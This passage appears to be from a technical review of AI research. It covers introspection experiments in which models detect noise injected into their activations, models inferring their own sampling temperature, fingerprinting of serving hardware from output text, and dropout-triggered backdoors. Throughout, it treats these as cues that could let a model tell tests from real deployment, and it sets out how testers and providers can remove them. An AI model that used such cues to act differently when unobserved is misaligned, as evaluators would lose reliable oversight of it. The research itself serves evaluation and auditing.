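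Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained models to identify which of ten sentences had a vector injected into its activations. Training with concept vectors raised the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Training with random Gaussian vectors raised it only to 14.9%, and did not improve the accuracy of two larger Llama models. Learning to detect one kind of disturbance may therefore give little ability to detect another.

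### Why random noise gives conflicting results

Several of these studies also used random vectors as a control, usually to show that concept vectors do more than disturb the model. The models mostly failed to report the random vectors, which seems at first to conflict with the LawZero results.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a vector during the first part of a conversation and removed the vector before asking the model about it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into three smaller models at one of ten words and asked them to name the position or answer "none". The table compares results from these and the other studies for random disturbances and concept vectors.

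| Study | Measure | Random disturbance | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Trials with a reported injection | 9%, using a longer vector | About 20% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Rise in the probability of "yes" | 0.24 points | 21.1 points |
| Zou and colleagues | Correct position (chance 10%) | 0% to 6.7% | 48% to 84% |
| Rivera and Africa, Gemma 2 9B after training | Trials with a reported injection | 6% | 90.8% |
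| Fornasiere and colleagues | Correct sentence (chance 50%) | About 80% to 100% | Not tested |

Zou and colleagues take their result as evidence against a general anomaly detector. Their random vectors were as long as the concept vectors, three to six times the length of the original activations, and a general detector should have responded to so large a change. But the models reported a position no more often with random vectors than on clean prompts.

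The question each study asked may explain part of the difference. Lindsey, Pearson-Vogel and Zou all asked about an injected thought or concept, and a random vector does not represent one, so "no" is a reasonable answer. Rivera and Africa included random vectors in training as cases to reject. Fornasiere and colleagues asked only whether there had been a perturbation. Zou and colleagues also chose the strength, layer and concepts that gave the best results for concept vectors, which favors those vectors in the comparison.

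The studies also used different types of noise. The other studies added a vector in a single random direction, whereas the LawZero researchers drew new random numbers for every token, in both components of every layer. A single unfamiliar direction might be easier for a model to ignore than a disturbance that affects every step of its computation. None of these studies varied the question and the type of noise separately, so the cause of the different results remains uncertain. Defensive noise usually varies from token to token, so it resembles the LawZero noise more than a fixed vector.

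### Introspection or a general sense of irregularity

Whether these results count as introspection depends partly on the definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a modest one, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that caused the report. Locating a disturbed sentence meets this definition because the text is identical in both positions and only the activations differ.

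Lindsey's definition is stricter. The influence must not pass through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the fact about its own state before putting it into words. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly require a representation about the model's ordinary representations. They note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its output would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but few people would call this introspection. The LawZero experiments do not rule out such a mechanism.

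Critics have also proposed simpler explanations for the steering results. Hahami and colleagues found that steering made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" in general, including to the injection question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift on that question was almost identical to the shift on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater (correlation 0.999), so the shift could be fully explained without detection.

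A shift toward answering "yes" cannot explain success on the LawZero localization task, where the answers are "A" and "B". It could affect the yes-or-no task, but the control questions make it an unlikely explanation for the models that did well there. The two studies' results for Llama-3.1-8B are also consistent. The model did poorly on LawZero's yes-or-no task but could locate disturbances, and Hahami and colleagues found that it could pick the right sentence out of five up to about 88% of the time.

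Another criticism is that models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, so the model seemed to detect an anomaly and then fill in a common word.

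They also found a more specific bias than a general shift toward yes. At some layers, steering made a model just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at the best layers, Qwen3-235B agreed 29% of the time at one setting that it felt as though it had hands, though it said yes more often when asked about an injection in itself. Fornasiere and colleagues did not ask whether someone had disturbed another model's activations, so their controls do not rule out this kind of bias in the yes-or-no task.

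Singh and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish a change to their activations from a strange prompt. In some trials they injected a vector, and in others they used a prompt that said the model was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified the strange prompts as injections. When they added prompt manipulation as a possible answer, the models still could not tell the two apart. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt changes the activations too, so a model might have access to its internal state and be mistaken only about the cause.

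The LawZero experiments answer this criticism only in part. A model could detect or locate a disturbance from a general sense that one sentence is irregular. To name the disturbance, it must also distinguish between the two kinds, since both are irregular, and the two Qwen models showed some ability to do this without examples. But the researchers never compared noise in the activations with strange text, such as a misspelled or out-of-place sentence. Qwen3-32B, their best-documented case, is one of the models that confused noise with strange text in the tests by Singh and colleagues.

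The simple rule that Singh and colleagues describe would be enough for a deployment signal if its output affected the model's behavior, even without strict introspection. Confusing noise with strange text would still weaken the signal, because ordinary users often write strange prompts, and the resulting false alarms would lower the likelihood ratio.

A model's answers may also understate what it can detect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. In some conditions with steering, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. With a plain description of the injection, the final answer was yes only 0.3% of the time. Adding a document that explained how a model might introspect raised this to 39.9%, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. They also tested random noise in most of the same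 conditions, and it had little effect on the final answers, so the hidden signal may exist only for injected concepts.

### Differences from real deployment

The LawZero results show that models can detect noise under favorable conditions, with noise in one sentence per trial and clean text around it. A defense would more likely add noise to every token in a session, including the question, leaving no clean text for comparison. A model might still recognize the noise by comparing its activations with patterns it learned in training, and a long session would give it many more tokens to use. But noise throughout the session could also disrupt the computation that detects it. Tests on single sentences can't settle whether a model would detect noise in every token.

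Detection also depends on the strength of the noise. At a dropout rate of 0.1, which is common in language model training, six of the eight models still scored at chance in the localization task, and only Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B had begun to detect the disturbance. The near-perfect scores therefore come from much stronger disturbances than many models would encounter. Models might still be able to recognize dropout in training, because it affects all of the text, whereas the test sentences were short.

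A model trained with dropout might be better at recognizing it. Fornasiere and colleagues call this a key question for future work, and cite Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as a recent large model trained with ordinary dropout. They also suggest letting models reason before they answer, and testing random numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Quantization would be especially useful to test because a provider might evaluate a full-precision model but deploy a quantized one.

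All of the LawZero tasks asked directly about a disturbance, which real users would hardly ever do. Lindsey's results suggest that the question makes a large difference. When Claude Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised its yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognized the injected concept. Random noise has no concept to recognize, so a similar test using noise would need some other sign that the model had detected the noise.

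The LawZero controls measured how noise affects answers to simple, unrelated questions, but none of the experiments tested whether a model changes its conduct because it has detected noise. The closest evidence comes from Rivera and Africa, who tested whether models trained to detect steering could also resist it. They used vectors that pushed the models toward wrong answers to factual questions. After the training, all five models gave the intended wrong answer more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed coherent and gave the wrong answer. The trained models had learned to report a disturbance but not to act on it, so the result does not show what a model would do if training rewarded it for using the signal.

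The later study by Zou and colleagues leaves the same gaps. They propose testing whether their "gate heads", the attention components that control whether a model reports an injection, also respond to other disturbances and contribute to unprompted reports. A more direct experiment on defensive noise would add it throughout sessions, at the strength engineers use, and compare the model's behavior with and without it. It would also need to control for the ordinary errors that noise causes. One option is to train two copies of a model, with noise predicting a change in the rewarded behavior for only one of them, and then give both the same noise.

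## A language model's knowledge of its own sampling temperature

Noise in a model's activations disturbs its computation of next-token probabilities. Sampling randomness enters afterwards, when separate software draws a token using those probabilities. Unless the prompt states the sampling temperature, the model can learn about it only from the resulting text.

For each possible next token i, the model computes a score uᵢ, called a logit. At temperature T, the software draws token i with probability

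pᵢ(T) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T).

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. The odds between two tokens at temperature T are therefore their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a model asked to pick a drink gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% at temperature 1, which is odds of 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 9², or 81 to 1, and the probabilities become 98.8% and 1.2%. At temperature 2 the odds are 3 to 1.

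### Estimating the temperature from outside

A user who asked for a drink fifty times would get "coffee" on average about five times at temperature 1 and 0.6 times at temperature 0.5. If the user guessed 1 after three or more coffees and 0.5 otherwise, the guess would be right about 89% of the time when the temperature was 1 and 98% of the time when it was 0.5.

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two tokens at temperature 1, and q₁ and q₂ are the frequencies the user observes, then T = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂). With 494 teas and 6 coffees in 500 answers, this gives ln(9)/ln(82.3), or 0.50. The formula still works if the service discards the least likely tokens before drawing, as many do, because rescaling the remaining probabilities doesn't change their ratios.

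The user must know p₁ and p₂, either because the service reports them or because it runs a model that anyone can download. Inferring the decoding settings of four versions of GPT-3 cost between $0.80 and $40. Naseh and colleagues chose those settings themselves and did not attack a company's live product. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) describes a related method that uses only prompts and answers to estimate how many tokens a service keeps.

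Even at temperature zero, a service's output may vary a little because of rounding differences between batches. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose measuring this variation by the temperature at which an ideal system's output would vary as much.

### What a model could learn from its own text

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the software appends each sampled token to the text and feeds it back into the model. Until the first sampled token is fed back, the model's activations are the same at every temperature. So a model that answers "high" or "low" in a single word at the start of a conversation can't be using any information about its temperature.

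A model that can't detect its temperature could still identify it more often than chance. Suppose that the model's probabilities at temperature 1 are 60% for "low" and 40% for "high", and that these don't depend on the real setting. It will answer "low" 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 57% of the time at 1.5, because lowering the temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely. If half the trials use each setting, the model will be right 56% of the time. If the probabilities were reversed, it would be right only 44% of the time.

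From the second token on, the sampled text gives the model evidence of its temperature. The model receives the token that the software drew, and its attention components can bring in information from the previous position, where it computed the probabilities, so it could in principle compare the two. The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. At temperature 1, the average surprise equals the entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of how uncertain the prediction is. In the drinks example, both are 0.33, but at temperature 0.5 the average surprise falls to 0.13. Text that is consistently less surprising than the model's probabilities imply therefore points to a temperature below 1, and text that is consistently more surprising points to a temperature above 1.

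*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) shows that a fairly short text contains enough evidence to estimate its sampling temperature. The method finds the temperature at which the logits of the sampled tokens add up to the total expected from the model's probabilities. Mikhaylovskiy tested it on 200-token texts, ten for each temperature setting, from almost 0 to 2.4. For most models, estimates in the middle of this range were close to the true temperature. They were less accurate at high temperatures, for unknown reasons, and at low ones, where different settings often produce the same text.

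The accuracy of the estimates depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the text often did nearly as well as the writer itself, but for some pairs of models the estimate had little or no relation to the true temperature. A model that could use its own predictions would therefore have an advantage over a reader who had only the text. It would still have to exclude text it did not write, because human writing also has a measurable temperature, from about 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes. A long document pasted in by a user could distort an estimate that covered the whole conversation.

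### The dispute over temperature reports

Mikhaylovskiy's calculation runs in a separate program, and a model doesn't necessarily do anything like it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan examined what a model reports when asked about its sampling temperature. They used Gemini Pro 1.0 in late 2024, at a low temperature of 0.5 and a high temperature of 1.5.

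Asking the model directly to estimate its sampling temperature mostly failed. It usually replied that it had none, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. In the prompt that worked, the model was told to write a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph on whether the temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finally the word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered HIGH.

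Comsa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection under their modest definition. The temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its answer. They present the case as a conceptual example and did not measure accuracy. Two of the ten further high-temperature answers they print end in LOW.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. They compare the model to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on them during the night, and reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

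The first experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, with three runs for each prompt. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported its temperature as HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. Three of the four also reported HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

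The second experiment used the sentences written at temperatures up to 0.5 or from 1.5 upward. It compared three kinds of judgment:

- the report that the writer gave in the same answer as the sentence;
- a fresh judgment by the same model, which saw the prompt type and the sentence;
- a judgment by a different model with the same information.

None was more accurate than random guessing, which is right about 50% of the time when two answers are equally common. The writers' own reports were no better than other models' judgments.

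The first experiment is strong evidence that these models judge temperature from style, but the second is weaker evidence about privileged access than it seems. A model that answers HIGH for every crazy sentence and LOW for every factual one will be right on half of each, because half of each come from low temperatures. This pulls overall accuracy toward 50%, so only the neutral sentences can reveal any ability. The comparison was also uneven, because the writers reported at the temperature under test, which could be as high as 2, while the judges ran at temperature 0. Even a perfect estimator could infer little about temperature from a single sentence.

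Later writers have mostly accepted the objection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites the temperature reports as a case in which models rely on cues that anyone can use. Singh and colleagues agree that introspection requires privileged access but argue that this is not enough, since every task a model performs uses its internal states. A model that compared the drawn tokens with its own earlier predictions might count as introspecting under Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider would have to run the whole model over the text to get the same numbers. It is less clear whether this would satisfy Lindsey's stricter definition, because the drawn tokens are text the model has already written.

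### Evidence from 2026

The most relevant newer experiments look for the internal comparison instead of asking the model about its temperature. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web texts at several temperatures. The entropy of its predictions stayed about level through the text at temperature 1, fell steadily at lower temperatures, and rose at a high one.

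To find the cause, they added one token to the end of a fixed text and varied that token from the most likely to quite unlikely ones. The less likely the token, the more uncertain the model's next prediction became. They also found directions in the activations that represent how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations toward high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them toward low surprise reduced it. The temperature therefore affects the model's later computation through the surprise of the tokens it receives.

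Factors other than temperature can also produce this effect. Chat models' predictions had three to four times lower entropy on text they had written than on other text, so unexpected tokens could come from a high temperature or a different author. In chats, entropy also falls after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected, which could look like the effect of a low temperature.

A model might also track surprise without being able to report it. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether someone else had written (prefilled) the beginning of its answer. The model often detected prefilling, but it did so by comparing the answer with the topic it had settled on while reading the question. Altering that stored topic changed the model's judgment, but applying only the part of the alteration that lay along the entropy and surprise directions did not. They did not test temperature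 reports, which might use another mechanism.

Models also rarely volunteer such observations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 2,772 items based on conversations in which the researchers had replaced some of the assistant's turns. Some frontier models could detect the replacements when asked, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ever mentioned them when just continuing the conversation. Similarly, a model might have information about its temperature even if it never comments on it.

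Outsiders can no longer repeat the elephant experiment on some of the newest models. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a study of long prompts, requested temperature 0 for every call, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not accept the setting and ran at their defaults. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) ran repeat tests on nine models that offer no temperature control. Developers can still vary the temperature of their own models, and anyone can do so with open-weight ones.

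### Temperature as a sign of deployment

Tests and real services often use different temperatures, because testers want repeatable results. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often models make up facts, used temperature 0 for most models. It kept the default of 1 for Gemini, as Google recommends for Gemini 3, and the default for the GPT models, which do not let users change it. Claude Opus 4.5 made up facts at an average rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. Based on these scores alone, a tester would see no reason to use the same temperature as the real service, although the difference in temperature might be detectable in the text.

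A short answer would seldom reveal the sampling temperature. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers, about the same as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.7% and 0.3%. Suppose every token were such a choice, and the model ran at temperature 0 in tests and temperature 1 in deployment. In deployment, the less likely token would appear at least once in 6% of 20-token answers, but in 95% of 1,000-token answers. It would almost never appear in the tests, so its presence would be strong evidence against a test at temperature 0. Real answers also contain some much less certain tokens, which would reveal the temperature sooner. Models that reason at length before answering produce plenty of text to examine.

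Smaller differences in temperature take more samples to detect. For example, distinguishing a temperature of 0.7 from 1 would take about four times as many choices between tea and coffee as distinguishing 0.5 from 1.

If half of all tests used the same temperature as the deployed service, identifying that temperature would only double the odds that the model was deployed, however much text it had to judge from. Identifying a temperature of 0 would point to a test, unless some customers also used that setting for real work.

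Testers can remove the signal by using the service's temperature and averaging over repeated runs, which takes more computation but doesn't change the service. When a provider fixes the temperature for everyone, outside tests through the ordinary interface already run at the same temperature as real use.

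## Identifying a serving system from a model's answers

The hardware and software that run a model also leave traces in its text through rounding differences. These traces are present even at temperature zero, when there is no sampling. Random variation in the answers hides them from an observer.

### How a rounding difference changes a word

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so a rounding difference can change the text only where the top two logits are nearly equal. For example, Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On one serving system, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 37.75% and correctly answered no. On another, it gave "Yes" 56.22% and answered yes. On a third, the two answers were exactly tied.

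The logit for "No" was ahead by 0.5 on the first system and behind by 0.25 on the second. Such large differences are possible because these systems compute in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so two nearly equal results can round to values a whole step apart.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often choices are this close. Across 2.6 million tokens from three small models, the median gap between the top two logits ranged from 4 to 19, depending on the model. A gap of 4 makes the top token 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But about 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and switching to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063. The runner-up becomes the top token when the change is in its favor and larger than the gap.

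These figures suggest that roughly 0.3% of tokens should flip, because about 0.6% of gaps are smaller than 0.063 and half of the changes favor the runner-up. At that rate, the chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^L, or about 45% for a 200-token answer and 95% for a 1,000-token one. Cooper and colleagues found that between 31% and 100% of answers differed on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and the set of questions.

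### Thirty serving systems

Wimbauer and colleagues developed a way to identify the serving system from these flips. They combined four inference engines (the programs that batch requests and run the model on them), six versions of the attention software, and three types of GPU. Only 30 combinations worked, because not every engine supports every version of the attention software. They ran three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on each combination: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

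The attacker in this study knows the model and its system prompt, and sees only text. The researchers wrote four kinds of prompt, each aimed at a different stage of the computation:

- 5,000 yes-or-no questions, whose one-word answers depend almost entirely on how the system processed the prompt;
- 1,700 passages that contain a string of rare tokens for the model to repeat;
- 150 long texts that contain a number to find, which the system has to process in several chunks;
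- 100 requests to repeat a word or sentence 100 times, which make the system reuse stored results.

The researchers converted each answer to a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for "yes" or 0.4 for 40 repetitions out of 100. They then trained separate classifiers to identify the engine, the attention software and the GPU.

At temperature zero, the classifiers identified every component perfectly with as few as 113 prompts, and identified the engine reliably with about ten. The perfect score is less surprising because the system under test was always one of the 30 in the training data and gave the same answers again. Wimbauer and colleagues describe the task as retrieval. The result shows that the systems' answers differ enough to tell the components apart.

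The classifiers also worked under some conditions they weren't trained on. With system prompts from real chatbots, which the attacker was assumed to have extracted, accuracy was about 99.7%. Batch size mattered more. Classifiers trained on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests and tested on batches of 256 identified the GPU with 97% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B but 68% for Qwen3-4B.

### Sampling weakens the fingerprint

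Sampling makes answers vary on every system, which obscures the differences between systems. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, across the three models when the attacker collected 50 answers to each prompt.

| Component | Chance | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Attention software | 17 | 100 | 71 | 58 | 46 |
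| GPU | 33 | 100 | 78 | 59 | 58 |

The averages hide large differences between models. At a temperature of 0.6, accuracy in identifying the GPU was 77% with Qwen2.5-7B and about 50% with the other two models.

The attacker needs repeated answers because sampling turns a fixed difference between systems into a difference in how often they give a particular answer. In the World Cup example, the first system would answer "Yes" 38% of the time at temperature 1 and the second 56%. An attacker choosing between the two systems from one answer would be right 59% of the time. Counting the yeses in 50 answers would raise this to about 91%. In the experiments, accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 answers per prompt, so more repetition would not have restored the perfect scores.

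The attacker also has to know the temperature. When the researchers trained the classifiers at one temperature above zero and tested them at another, accuracy fell to between 38% and 49% for the engine, 30% and 38% for the attention software, and 34% and 42% for the GPU, which is close to chance. The frequencies depend on the temperature as well as the system. The first system in the example would answer "Yes" 16% of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 36% at 0.9. A classifier trained at 0.3 would match the 36% to a system on which "No" led by 0.17 instead of 0.5.

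This obstacle is less serious than it appears from the figures, because many services leave the temperature at its default. An attacker who knows the model can also estimate the temperature from repeated answers before choosing the training data.

### What output probabilities add

An earlier paper, *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024), considered services that return the model's output probabilities as well as its text. The probabilities provide more information because rounding differences can alter them at every token, but alter the text only when they change which token is chosen.

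Zhang and colleagues asked language models to produce random words, because the probabilities of the leading candidates are then close together. They recorded the 256 highest values for each token, split each value into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier on these parts. With 256 requests, the classifier distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention software with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no errors on the nine combinations that used BF16. On cloud servers running the engine SGLang, it distinguished 16 combinations with 99.1% accuracy.

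These scores are not directly comparable with those of Wimbauer and colleagues, who identified each component separately and used different systems. Both methods depend on knowing the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on some language models and tested it on others, it identified which of four number formats was in use only 23% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

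The study also found systems that these methods could not distinguish. Two older GPUs of the same generation, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, gave indistinguishable results, as did different versions of Nvidia's CUDA software on the same GPU.

### Masking the fingerprint with noise

A provider could hide the fingerprint by adding its own noise. Wimbauer and colleagues suggest adding it to the input or the weights, and Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the returned logits. Neither group measured how well its defense works.

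To hide the differences between systems, masking noise has to be large enough to change some answers that would otherwise stay the same. In the World Cup example, it would have to make both systems answer sometimes yes and sometimes no. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this acceptable for most everyday uses but possibly not for medical decisions or safety-critical control.

The noise would mainly affect choices where the model has little preference between the options, so it might reduce accuracy only slightly. It would reduce consistency much more. By Cooper and colleagues' figures, noise that typically changed the gap between the top two logits by 0.1 would flip about 0.5% of tokens. That would alter about 63% of 200-token answers at temperature zero, and customers who need to replay an answer exactly could no longer do so.

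Collecting many answers to the same prompt partly overcomes the noise, just as averaging a database's repeated answers removes noise that is drawn fresh each time. The sampling experiments show this indirectly, because sampling is equivalent to adding noise to the logits. Many engines implement it that way. For each token, they draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, multiply it by the temperature, and add the result to the token's logit. They then pick the token with the largest total. At a temperature of 0.9, the noise added to the gap between two tokens' logits has a standard deviation of about 1.6, roughly 26 times the typical effect of changing the GPU. With 50 answers per prompt, Wimbauer and colleagues' classifiers still identified the GPU 58% of the time and the engine 76% of the time.

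A provider could stop this averaging with sticky noise like Diffix's, seeded from the prompt and a secret value. This could also keep the service repeatable. An attacker could still combine evidence from many different prompts, because each would have its own noise.

Wimbauer and colleagues consider limits on the number and length of prompts the easiest defense to deploy, because they hardly affect service quality. An attacker can get around these limits by spreading the queries over several accounts.

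A user would have trouble recognizing a mask of this kind, because rounding already makes answers vary at temperature zero. Cooper and colleagues found that up to 25% of pairs of answers from a single GPU differed because the batches differed.

### Checking what a provider sells

Customers cannot inspect the servers, but they can use the same fingerprint to check that they are getting the hardware and precision they pay for. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that regulators and auditors could use such methods to verify which hardware and software a supplier uses. Hardware that differs from what the contract specifies might lack promised security features or be in a different country.

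Honest mistakes are another reason to check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. It also cites tests in which some companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in tool use.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, removes the sampling noise by sharing the seed. It works in four steps:

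1. The provider generates an answer with an agreed seed.
2. The customer, or an auditor, runs a trusted copy of the model over the same text to get the logits for every token.
3. The auditor regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed, adds it to the logits, and finds the token that should have won.
4. If the provider's token is different, the auditor records how far its total falls short of the winner's, and averages these shortfalls over many tokens.

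Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, and the rest usually have small shortfalls. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 produces larger shortfalls. Averaged over 300 tokens, the shortfall was higher for a randomly chosen 4-bit sample than for a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting smaller changes took more text, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored in 8 bits.

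Differences between honest systems make the check less sensitive. When the honest versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on a mix of GPU types, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. The score reliably detected this change when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services that ran Llama 3.1 8B. The audit ran at temperature zero, which needs no shared seed, and used about 500,000 tokens per service. Results from Groq and SiliconFlow fitted the precision they advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A larger difference from the reference therefore doesn't show that a service's quality is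 worse. A dishonest provider could also pass such an audit by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

Masking noise would interfere with these checks, because an auditor would have to accept larger deviations as normal. A provider could avoid this by generating the noise from a secret seed and sharing the seed only with the auditor, who could then reproduce the noise.

### Deterministic inference

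Engineers have been working since 2025 to make answers repeatable, mainly for debugging, testing and reinforcement learning. Most of this work aims at batch invariance, meaning that a request gets exactly the same result whichever other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab drew attention to the problem with an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same input at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab's batch-invariant routines gave the same answer in all 1,000 runs on Qwen3-8B, but reduced throughput by about 61.5%.

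LMSYS reduced this slowdown in SGLang but still recommended its deterministic mode primarily for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that a single request that needs a deterministic answer can also force its whole batch through the slower routines, which reduced throughput by 56% in one test. It proposes generating text with the fast method, checking it against a deterministic computation, and going back if the two disagree. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch fixed, so that the ordinary fast routines always add numbers in the same order.

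The slowdown from deterministic inference has shrunk considerably in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant routines with minimal overhead for a large production model. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many fast routines are already batch-invariant and the variation comes from how engines choose among them. Fixing the few values that this choice depends on made each token take 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' existing deterministic modes. vLLM, another widely used engine, has a deterministic mode that is still in beta, though its developers have verified it on dozens of models (vLLM, *Batch Invariance*).

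Batch invariance would make the fingerprint clearer, because it removes the variation within each system and leaves the differences between systems. A service that always gave the same answer at temperature zero would be easier to match to a reference system, and one mismatch could rule out a candidate. Batch invariance would also help honest auditors, because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, an auditor with the same device and software could rerun the model and check for exact equality.

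Removing the fingerprint requires making different hardware give the same results. Cooper and colleagues' fixed-order routine, ReproFuse, does this for a model's linear layers, which account for most of the computation. It avoids the specialized circuits whose rounding varies between GPU generations. In their tests on three GPU types, the answers differed on only one problem, because of a single token. But the attention software still rounded differently on the H100, whose logits exactly matched those from the other GPUs at only about 10% of positions. The GPU would therefore be very hard to identify from the text but could still be identifiable from the returned probabilities.

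Deterministic routines can also remove a possible deployment signal. DeepSeek designed its routines to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use, and Xin and colleagues' trainer exactly reproduced the serving engine's probabilities. If developers also tested a model with the same routines and hardware, rounding would not show whether the model was being tested or deployed.

### Limits of the evidence

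The text-only results come from small models on open-source software. An attacker needs a working copy of each candidate system to collect training data, which is impractical for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wimbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work on those systems. They argue that larger models should be easier to fingerprint, because rounding differences grow with the amount of computation, but they did not test any.

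There is also no evidence that a model detects this fingerprint itself. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that models prompted to identify their inference engine could tell some engines apart, but by differences in how the engines handle text, not by rounding. The classifiers that use rounding are separate programs trained on answers from many systems. A model would have to recognize the same small differences while running on only one system, without results from others to compare.

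## Backdoors triggered by dropout or by hardware

The system a model runs on can change the model's behavior even if the model does not recognize that system. A supplier can prepare the weights so that the same unaltered input gets the right answer under one set of running conditions and a wrong answer under another. Most backdoors in image classifiers instead depend on a trigger in the input, such as a white square in a corner of the picture, which the attacker has to get in front of the camera and defenders can search for.

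### Dropout as a trigger

Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, presented what they describe as the first backdoor of this kind. The supplier picks one or more neurons and trains the network to return a fixed "target" label whenever all of them output zero. Otherwise the classifier works normally. If dropout stays on after training, it will occasionally zero out all the chosen neurons by chance, and the classifier will give the target label to whatever picture it is processing.

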